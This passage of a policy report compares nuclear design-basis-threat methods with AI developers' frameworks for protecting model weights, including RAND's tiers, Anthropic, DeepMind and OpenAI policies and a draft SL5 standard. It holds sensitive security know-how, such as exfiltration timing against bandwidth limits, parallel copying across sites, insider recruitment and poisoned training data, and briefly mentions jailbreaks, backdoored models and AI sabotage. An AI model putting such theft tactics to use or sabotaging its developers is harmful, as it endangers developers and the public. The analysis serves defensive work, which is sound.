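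### Existing protection and motive

The two methods treat existing security differently. The IAEA leaves existing security out of the screening so that an operator can't later remove it. To estimate an attacker's chance of success, RAND assumes the victim is an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. If an attack targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes the company has that defence.

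Some baseline is useful for AI because a capability test cannot separate a hobbyist from a spy when there is no protection, but the difference is large against ordinary company security. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring the baseline measures separately and then judging attackers against them. This would address the IAEA's concern, because the company could not remove those measures later.

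RAND's tiers rank attackers by capacity, whatever their motives. The scores do include a judgement about whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk of an attack if it were necessary to steal the weights, but this assumes that the attacker wants them. The protesters in the exercise might qualify for OC2 on their skills, even though they have no interest in obtaining a copy of the weights.

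Some companies also consider motive when deciding which attackers to plan for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's argument about models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model have low to medium resources, so they are unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat at the OC3 level. The argument is sensible for those people, but the thief and the user may be different people. In the exercise, the criminals have the skills to steal the model, and a customer who wants a weapon would be enough to give them a motive.

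### The attacker beyond the company's limit

Under the threat statement, the company is responsible for defending against an operation by 60 people, but the state is mainly responsible if the service sends 600. RAND describes what the company itself would need in both cases and does not cover government measures. But it expects that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to implement every SL5 measure.

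Neither approach fully solves the problem. The company can't tell at the start whether it faces an operation of 60 people or one of 600, since both might begin with the same misleading email. Soldiers can reinforce a reactor's guards after an alarm, but a government that waits for an alarm from an AI company may arrive after the weights have been copied. To help, the government would have to act earlier, for example by warning the company, helping to vet its staff or disrupting the foreign operation.

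RAND's approach makes the missing protection easier to see, because a company that has reached SL4 knows it still lacks SL5, whoever is responsible for providing it. The nuclear approach makes it clearer whom to hold responsible. An AI developer needs both kinds of information. Who should set the limit is a separate question.

### A tested design or a list of measures

Under the IAEA's performance-based approach, the company would write attack scenarios and show the regulator that its protection stops them. RAND instead lists measures for each security level. A list may not be enough, as a simple calculation shows for one SL4 measure, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights.

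Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry them out in about 27 minutes. With a hardware limit of 10 megabits a second, the theft would take more than 18 days. If the company needs a week to notice the unusual traffic and cut the connection, the limit prevents the theft. But if the thieves copy different parts of the file from all three data centres at once, they need only about six days, so they get the weights before the company acts, even with the limit installed at every site.

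RAND reports that the experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would do little harm to legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would do severe harm. A scenario could help settle this for a particular company, because the answer depends on the size of its model, its normal traffic and how quickly it responds.

At SL3, RAND's lists require testing by an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code. SL4 adds manual and automated attempts to extract the weights. RAND offers the lists as guidance and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The NRC, by contrast, tests plants itself with mock attacks.

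A different approach starts with the loss, and Comer and Young (2026) apply it to an AI data centre facing a state attacker in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They begin with the system's goals and the losses it must avoid, and they treat work that starts from the threat as a matter of tactics. The company in the exercise could adopt a rule that no single person or machine can ever export the full weights. This rule doesn't depend on a correct guess about the criminals. The company would still need a description of the attacker to decide how strongly to enforce it, and Comer and Young include the state attacker in their problem statement.

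### Where the nuclear comparison weakens

The biggest difference is that someone can steal weights without going near the building. Sandia's timing method covers the few minutes attackers take to cross a site, from the first alarm to the vault. Online attackers may spend months inside a network before they steal anything, and RAND says that most advanced, persistent intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Barriers add little until someone notices the attackers. A threat statement also has to cover a long campaign as well as a single attempt. The number of attackers may become a poorer guide to their strength as AI systems start to carry out parts of attacks.

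Copying also changes how late defenders can stop a theft. Someone who steals uranium still has to get it off the site, but weights copied over a network are already out when the transfer finishes. Defenders therefore have to stop the theft before the copying is complete, much as they would with sabotage.

Weights in constant use are also harder to lock away than nuclear fuel. Under RAND's SL5 list, weights stay on a completely isolated network except when in production use, and RAND said in 2024 that serving customers at that level needed more research. Its experts strongly supported confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, though the technology was not yet ready for this use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that hardware-enforced protection could greatly reduce the number of points where an attacker can reach the weights.

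The weights are also held in several places. The IAEA tailors a DBT to a facility or to an activity such as transport, while RAND had to consider training, research, internal use, public access and copies that run on another organisation's premises. An AI threat statement would have to apply to the weights wherever they go, including to a cloud provider's building, because an attacker needs only the least protected copy. The IAEA's use of DBTs for transport suggests that its method could handle this, but the state would have to decide which company was the operator at each stage.

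The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that many current data-centre controls remain useful, but that standards still need to define weights as critical data and set common terms for events such as weight theft. It also finds that the networks connecting AI chips lack points where a company could inspect and block traffic. A threat statement can't add those points, although a scenario based on the statement might reveal that they are missing.

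### The case for simple tiers

A government might take years to write a DBT for each AI developer, and most of the people who needed to discuss it would be unable to read it. RAND's tiers are public, so a small company without security clearances can use them, as can a foreign regulator or a journalist checking a developer's promises. Attackers can read them too, but the tiers don't describe any particular company's defences.

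RAND wanted companies and policymakers to have a common vocabulary, and others have started to use it. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, proposes protecting against operations of about 100 people, one year and up to $10 million, which are the OC4 figures applied to tampering instead of theft. RAND has also extended the five tiers to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. Such insights are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories.

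However, two companies may both claim to be secure against OC3 even though one has concentrated on defending against hackers and the other on threats from its own staff. RAND recognises that the tiers simplify a continuous range of attackers, and it tells companies to adjust their security where their own threats differ. A short threat statement beside the tier would show those adjustments.

### Proposals that come close to an AI design basis threat

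Several published proposals would supply parts of such a statement. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers define the attacker before they test a model, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. The profile has six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. These would fill some of the gaps in the IAEA's model table, especially the one concerning time. But Zhang covers people who misuse a model after its developer has released the weights, so the profile would need more attributes to cover theft, such as access to an insider.

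*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with the defence and homeland security departments to develop a security standard for AI data centres. The departments could contribute threat information that companies lack. NIST has also drafted an analysis of threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security. The draft compares these data centres with older high-performance computing systems and gives basic recommendations.

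To turn this work into a DBT, a government would have to name the attackers a developer must defeat, say where the developer's responsibility ends, and test the developer's protection against those attackers. A standard could instead work like a prescriptive nuclear rule, which would be easier for small developers to follow but would depend on officials having anticipated the right attack.

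## Which attackers developers have undertaken to stop, 2023 to 2026

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a threat statement is its frontier safety framework, a policy the company writes for itself about severe risks from its models. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company's basic promise is to add certain safeguards, including stronger protection for the weights, if a model gains a certain dangerous ability.

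Nuclear officials start with the attackers and then design security to stop them, whereas AI developers start with what the model can do. Developers vary a great deal in how much they say about who might steal a model.

### Anthropic's list of attackers

In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* called for protecting frontier models far beyond standard commercial practice. The company's first policy, two months later, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), its own scale, which does not match RAND's SL1 to SL5. At ASL-3, the policy called for hardening security against non-state attackers and for some defence against states.

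In October 2024, Anthropic clarified which attackers ASL-3 covered. It put the standard into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard was required for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out this ability but had not confirmed it.

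Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out protections against hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised crime, terrorists, corporate spies and some employees. It also includes state-sponsored groups whose attacks are broad and not aimed at Anthropic. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from undiscovered software flaws.

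Anthropic excluded these attackers because, it said, the model should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is plausible for a state with its own weapons scientists, which gains little from a model that can help a science graduate. But a state that stole the weights could pass them on, or lose them to someone who does need the help.

Under ASL-3, Anthropic undertakes to stop "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones, and it defines both by their access. An insider is sophisticated if he has standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. Basic insiders would first have to break into those systems. The exclusion therefore extends to any engineer with the right permissions, even one with no talent for espionage.

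Before 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why Anthropic widened the exclusion. The company's weapons scenarios involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a way of writing requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than from theft. It also thought relatively few employees could steal the model. For models that automate AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which doesn't require theft.

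The argument about numbers of users holds only if the thief keeps the copy to himself. An employee who posted the weights online would give an unguarded model to anyone with the hardware to run it. Having few people with access reduces the risk, but the NRC's first design basis threat and RAND's OC3 tier both include an insider with access. So although ASL-3 and SL3 have similar names and cover many of the same outsiders, a company could meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

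Anthropic employees who need the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires. The company has also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, although it called this control preliminary in 2025. These measures were among more than 100 new controls, and 5.2 percent of the company's employees worked on security or related tasks. The controls make theft by an engineer harder, but Anthropic doesn't promise that they will stop it.

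### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic had left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, intending to define them as models improved, but on 24 February 2026 it restructured the policy instead. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the protection it had envisaged might be impossible for one company to provide, as RAND had concluded about SL5.

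The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The security parts of these two sets compare as follows in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026.

| What the model can do | Recommended for the whole industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft, so that individuals and small teams don't become much more dangerous | Maintain ASL-3 protection or better |
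| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Security roughly in line with SL4 | Protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Roughly SL4, covering top states and malicious insiders up to the chief executive | Research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers; close monitoring of all critical development work |

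The gap is clearest in the middle row. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace a world-leading weapons specialist needs protection at about the level RAND designed for state attackers, but its firm plan is only for protection "at least as strong" as a standard that excludes states targeting the company. Anthropic may exceed that minimum but has not undertaken to do so.

An advantage of this arrangement over the NRC's 2003 process is that, as in the IAEA's method, an outsider can compare the protection the company thinks is necessary with the protection it plans to provide. Anthropic also promises to discuss any gap between the two in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

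The recommended level can also change. Anthropic says it depends on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible agreement to follow the same safety rules. For models that automate research, it adds that parties to the agreement need not treat each other as threats to their weights. A government could therefore leave the list of attackers by joining the agreement, even though its hackers would be just as capable.

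Anthropic has also made some of its promises conditional on its competitors' capabilities and precautions. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, again delaying if necessary. Neither promise covers the case where a competitor is at or near that level and cannot make such an argument. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, but does not promise one.

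### Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI

In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its framework for each of its Critical Capability Levels, the abilities at which a model could pose severe risk without further safeguards. The change was meant to help show where the company most needed to prevent theft. The framework borrows from RAND's scale. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update of 17 April 2026, the company raised the level for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". This is RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

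However, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to continue to develop or release a model without the recommended protection if it judges the existing protection adequate for some other reason. One reason the framework gives is that the protection matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. If two companies each protected a model at level 2 when level 3 was recommended, each could call its own security adequate by pointing to the other, and neither would have to improve.

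The clause has a serious argument behind it. If an equally dangerous model is easy to steal from a competitor, better security at Google DeepMind does less to protect the public. The company calls AI safety a global public good and says that some safeguards lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them. But this argument is about how much one company can achieve, and attackers are just as capable when a competitor is equally exposed.

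OpenAI's security measures also depend on what its models can do. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, for example, find and exploit undiscovered flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level. It announced stronger protection and encryption for weights, isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, and more monitoring.

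OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The NRC's 2003 orders gave nuclear plants much longer to adapt to new requirements.

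The August announcement doesn't name a class of attacker. "Enhanced" means only that protection is stronger than it was, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI designed it to stop a criminal group or an intelligence service. Some of the measures address a different danger, that the model itself could harm outsiders. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's work on monitoring and containment partly to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Isolating a test environment can guard against this kind of harm as well as against attacks on the model.

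| Company and date | What triggers stronger security | Attackers named | Attackers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3, May 2025 | Possible significant help to people with basic training in making weapons of mass destruction | Criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, corporate spies, employees without access to the weights, untargeted state-sponsored attacks | States targeting Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, insiders with access |
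| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | A model that reaches a capability level for misuse | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | None by name, though Level 2+ is well below RAND's level for state operations |
| OpenAI, Astra controls, August 2026 | Possible Critical cyber capability | None | None |

Meta and xAI have also published frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists both among nine companies that set capability thresholds. Unlike most of the others, xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, according to METR. Benchmarks make it clear when to strengthen security, but a company still has to decide which attackers that security should stop. Provisions on protecting weights are common (METR found them in 11 policies), but they often lack a detailed list of attackers.

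### What the laws require

European and American lawmakers have begun to give these frameworks legal force. The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A developer can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). The code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains. Developers who choose not to sign must still meet the Act's obligations.

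The Code comes closer to a design basis threat than the American laws do. Under the Code, each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its security is meant to stop, which must include non-state outsiders and insiders. The company must also consider other attackers it expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities. But each company writes its own goal, and the Code doesn't specify the number of attackers, their budget or the length of their campaign. "Insiders" could mean anyone from a receptionist to the engineer who maintains the servers, and the distinction between these kinds of insider is the most important one in Anthropic's list.

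As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks describing how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". That phrase covers every possible thief but does not specify how capable a thief the company must be able to stop. New York's RAISE Act likewise requires developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks.

The California law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives published promises some legal weight, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that undertakes to stop a foreign intelligence service takes on a legal risk that a rival with a vaguer framework avoids. A nuclear plant's owner cannot reduce its exposure this way, because the NRC defines the threat that the plant must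 defend against.

### Grades and audits

Before Anthropic's rewrite, SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most of them could have improved a great deal by copying each other.

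The grades are weak evidence of whether a thief would succeed. SaferAI assessed companies' written commitments rather than their practices, and mostly checked whether a commitment existed without judging its quality. It also acknowledged that low scores may be natural in a young field, since it was comparing these companies with industries that have decades of practice.

In SaferAI's assessment, all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several judged their risk relative to competitors, and SaferAI warned that this could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

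An audit could test a developer's actual security, which a grading of its documents can't. Anthropic reported in 2025 that outside auditors had examined its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but it did not name the auditors or describe the suggestions. It also holds several audited general security certifications, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. These are evidence of a managed security programme, but they don't establish that the company could keep out the groups on its list. Anthropic says it also hires outside specialists to simulate attacks. This is closer to the NRC's mock assaults, but the company arranges the tests itself.

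Anthropic's 2026 policy adds more outside scrutiny, though most of it doesn't concern security. About once a year, a third party will check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good enough. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. The policy requires these experts to have experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, but not in testing data-centre security.

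Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company's automated testing system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons of attempts to get past its biological weapons filters. The test covered misuse through requests to the model, so it is not evidence about the theft of weights.

### Do developers choose the threat they can already meet?

An obvious objection is that a company will exclude the attackers it cannot stop. Anthropic's exclusion of some insiders invites suspicion because the company narrowed the standard in the same month that it first declared a model protected by it. Google DeepMind's comparison with other developers raises a similar problem. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz applies the objection to the requirement for strong arguments that replaced fixed safety levels, because Anthropic itself would "decide what is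 a good argument."

The objection is weaker against the 2025 exclusions. Anthropic based them on who would benefit from the model and how the harm would happen, and those reasons would apply even if security were free. The possibility of a public leak suggests that the reasons could be wrong, but they concern the threat. The timing alone doesn't show that the company chose which attackers to exclude based on what it could manage.

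By contrast, Anthropic's 2026 policy openly attributes the gap between the security it calls for and the security it promises to the limits of what one company can achieve in a competitive market. Its main argument is that if a careful developer stops to build stronger defences while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. It instead stated the higher requirement and admitted that it could not promise to meet it alone.

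This is a fair reason not to promise an indefinite pause, but a less convincing reason not to improve security, because a company can often do that while work continues. The question then is how much the extra protection would cost, and until recently developers had little evidence to offer.

In 2026 Anthropic built prototype environments with extreme security and ran real workflows in them to measure how much productivity fell. In May it postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could concentrate on more ordinary security improvements, and said that after early discussions it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, Anthropic (2026) reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built the prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It had put little of the effort into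 physical security of the same standard.

The change between May and October suggests that a company's first estimate of what is practical can be too pessimistic. It also supports part of Anthropic's reply, since the work took months and occupied people who could have made simpler improvements. Anthropic has not published a figure for the lost productivity, so outsiders can't yet judge whether that loss justifies the gap between its plan and SL4.

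Nuclear operators have made the same kind of argument about cost and feasibility, but they had to make it to a regulator, which rejected some of their requests. The government also accepted responsibility for defending against stronger attackers. When an AI developer excludes a foreign intelligence service from the attackers it undertakes to stop, no government agency becomes responsible for stopping that service as a result.

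## Designing against the strongest state programmes, 2025 to 2026

AI developers have mostly not committed to stopping a foreign state that sets out to steal their models. In March 2025 a group of security engineers began working out what it would take to stop one, and a year later they published a draft standard. Under the IAEA's method, officials would first look for evidence that such an attacker exists.

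### The public record

No public evidence establishes that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. As of December 2025, the International AI Safety Report had found no confirmed public case of such theft by anyone. The most commonly cited cases involve documents or a model's outputs rather than weights.

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) described a 2024 case in which a Google engineer took more than 500 documents on chip design. She pointed out that most people regard Google as a leader in security. The case is a good reason to include insiders in a threat statement, but the documents weren't model weights, and the theft alone doesn't show that a government was behind it.

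Another accusation concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by distilling OpenAI's o1. This allegation is against a company rather than a state. If it is true, DeepSeek copied some of o1's abilities without obtaining its weights. Researchers have also extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries, though what they recovered was far from a usable copy.

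A rival's rapid progress is weak evidence of theft. DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million on computing to train its V3 model, but that covered just the final training run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, and credits better algorithms for at least part of its success.

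In public sources, the claim that states are actively trying to steal from AI developers is mostly an inference, though governments may know more than they publish. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls it "very likely" that Chinese intelligence services are targeting American AI labs. That conclusion is reasonable given China's motives and abilities, but it comes from commentators rather than an intelligence agency.

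Officials following the IAEA's method could still put a foreign state on their list without waiting for a theft, but they would find little in the public record to help them decide how large an operation to plan for. The draft standard takes its figure for the size of the operation from RAND's top tier.

### The draft standard and its attacker

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security* to help protect a developer against operations in that tier, which involve about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research. Its best model would be worth more for speeding up the company's own research than for serving customers, and a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage the model.

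The standard therefore covers more than theft of weights, which was the subject of RAND's 2024 levels. It also covers research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, data going into the model, which an attacker could poison, and the model's outputs, which could help someone imitate it. The standard is meant to keep all of these intact and available as well as secret. Thiergart had argued in 2025 that security would still matter if China caught up, because two countries at nearly the same level would have more reason to sabotage each other.

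Each developer decides which of its models are dangerous or valuable enough to need this protection ("covered models" in the standard). A nuclear plant's owner cannot choose whether the design basis threat applies to its reactor.

The outer layer of the design is a network for development, training and internal use. It can link several of the company's own sites but has no connection to the outside world. The inner layer consists of "Weight Enclaves", which contain the systems that can read the weights of covered models and run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. The whole network has to be inside "Red Zones", sealed areas that follow US government rules for rooms where people handle highly classified intelligence.

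### A supplement to an existing catalogue

The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Many of the controls leave blanks for an organisation to fill in. For example, one requires two people to authorise certain actions but lets the organisation choose which actions. The overlay directs developers to concentrate on actions that involve covered models or the keys protecting them. At least one of the two people must hold the company's highest clearance for any operation on the weights.

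With an overlay, companies that already use the NIST catalogue do not have to start again and can see what is new. The web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated on 4 June, has 43 controls in ten families. Eleven controls concern systems and communications, and nine concern the supply chain. The rest range from staff vetting to door locks.

A company could meet all 43 and still fall well short of SL5. The list leaves out most of the ordinary high-security controls the company would also need, and the plan is to add them from existing Defense Department requirements. It covers facilities, hardware and staff first because a company can't obtain these quickly. The goal is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

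Chips show why developers are advised to start so early. An AI chip has to keep some data unencrypted while it computes. The standard requires the chip itself to control access to its memory, so that a hacker who takes over the host computer still can't read the weights. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this isolation depends on a secure area in the host's processor, and commercial designs generally aren't built to withstand physical attacks. A chip maker has to add stronger protection before it sends the design for manufacture, so developers need to ask for it years before they need the chips.

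Buildings have a similar problem, because it is much easier to put electromagnetic shielding into new walls than into a data centre that is already running. Computers leak faint electromagnetic signals that a well-equipped state can read from a distance. The standard requires shielded racks for systems that process covered models, and the specification it cites reduces these signals by 100 decibels, or to one ten-billionth of their power. The IAEA similarly advises nuclear operators to plan security into new sites from the start.

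### From the attacker to the requirement

A state in RAND's top tier may stay hidden for years, so a defence that depends on noticing the theft could fail. The standard requires a hardware limit on data leaving a Weight Enclave, set low enough that copying the weights out takes too long even if nobody notices.

Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the developer wants a theft to take at least three years. The developer would have to limit all outgoing traffic to about 170 kilobits a second, roughly a sixtieth of the 10-megabit limit in the earlier example. At six bytes a word, the enclave could send out about 3,500 words a second. If each AI agent using the model wrote 50 words a second, 70 agents would reach the limit.

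The authors suggest ways to work within such a limit. The enclave could remove the model's working notes and send only its answers, or it could send out a plan for an experiment for weaker models outside to carry out. The authors haven't settled on a number for the limit, and they warn that the control works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. If a thief could also compress the file to a quarter of its size, the theft would take nine months instead of three years.

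When the company links two sites, a state could intercept the traffic and exploit a flaw in the device that encrypts it, perhaps a flaw it planted at the factory. The standard requires at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls this the "Rule of Two". If the state had an independent 10 percent chance of breaking each device, it would have a 1 percent chance of breaking both.

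As with a reactor's two pumps, though, the chances may not be independent, for example if both manufacturers buy a component from the same supplier. The authors tell developers to investigate their suppliers' suppliers, but still aren't sure that any long-distance link can withstand this attacker. They don't allow direct network links between Weight Enclaves. Any transfer over the data limit has to travel on an encrypted physical device, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

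RAND gave its top attacker tier the highest possible score for getting an agent hired. The standard assumes that background checks will miss some of these agents. Only people with the highest of five company clearances may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including equipment suppliers, needs a constant escort, and at least two authorised people must be in the zone at all times.

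The state now has to recruit two people instead of one, which is harder but still possible for an operation with years to spend. Conspiracies were common even at the strongly protected organisations in the NRC's study of insider crimes. The company also has to do its own vetting. It uses a form modelled on the US government's security clearance questionnaire, but can rely only on information that a private employer can lawfully obtain. The authors admit that this vetting has inherent limits and that companies may need the government's help.

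The paper raises a similar doubt about inspection. The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify its Red Zones, and the paper lists as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance.

### The Task Force and the proposed sprint

The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart leads with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The task force had about 40 participants in May 2025. By March 2026 its technical side alone had about 100, including engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. The standard's acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, who don't necessarily endorse it.

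The group wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but doesn't ask them to adopt it now. This makes it easier for competing companies to take part, though a company that has prepared for SL5 still has to decide when to bear the cost of using it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that without a change of course, AI research will probably become automated before anyone reaches SL5, which would leave the standard's main use case, automated research, without the protection designed for it.

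Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government should do much of the preparation. He thinks companies will invest too little in security because they bear only part of the harm from an attack. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, for example, the developer's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer. A company could also fall behind its competitors if it spent heavily on security and they didn't.

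The essay, which IFP published in a collection of policy proposals, calls for a two-to-three-year national programme under the White House's National Security Council and science office. The government would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then build small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories.

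Nevo also wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using previously unknown software flaws, break-ins and employees' credentials. Developers would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. Unlike the NRC's mock attackers, these testers would not be limited to a stated threat, so they could show whether a developer's assumptions about its attackers were too weak.

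### Secrets that fit in someone's head

RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights covers unpublished methods that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen training method. Because the method can then be applied to one model after another, it may be worth more than any single model to a state that already has these resources. A criminal group may value it only for what a state would pay.

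With help from 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors, most carried over from RAND's work on weights. Six are specific to insights: coaxing information out of staff, exploiting former employees, watching staff from inside or outside the building, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The experts were most worried about attacks through people, and thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or exposed passwords.

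RAND proposes five insight security levels, one for each of its attacker tiers, in addition to its measures for weights. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice. At level 3, a company formally classifies its secrets, divides up its networks and sets up a programme to detect disloyal staff. At levels 4 and 5, it would need isolated, shielded facilities and vetting to government standards, and would have to restrict researchers' travel and communication. A company can choose different levels for its weights and its insights, so if it thought that spies were mainly after the weights, it might protect those at level 4 and its insights only at level 2.

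The measures that best protect weights do little to protect a short idea. With the three-year data limit in the example above, a 10-kilobyte description of a training method would leave the enclave in about half a second. An employee who remembers the method can disclose it without using the network, even after she has left the company and lost her access. Experts at RAND's workshop pointed out that some of the most important insights are simple enough to give away in a chat at a party.

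RAND's main answer is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people know a complete secret. This limits what one spy can learn, but it can also slow research, because researchers make progress by hearing about each other's work. RAND notes that some ideas are valuable for only a few weeks, because something better replaces them or a competitor finds them independently. A company could therefore reserve the strictest rules for the few ideas it expects to matter for years.

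### Could anyone actually do this?

There is little disagreement about systems connected to the internet. Nevo told AI Frontiers in April 2025 that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that an attacker can't extract its weights. By contrast, he said, decades of trial and error have shown that a cryptographic key can sign messages 100 million times without being revealed. The standard avoids the problem by banning outside connections. That may suit a model that only does research for its developer, but a company that sells access to its models would have to withhold its best one from customers or serve it with weaker protection. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could run a model for users at SL5 at all.

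It is less clear whether isolation would be enough. A developer still has to bring in training data, and an attacker could hide instructions or poisoned examples in it. The standard requires the developer to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it, but acknowledges that the best available screening can't stop a sophisticated attacker. It also describes attacks that move data out by combining several operations, each of which the rules allow. Even perfect enforcement of the rules would not stop these attacks.

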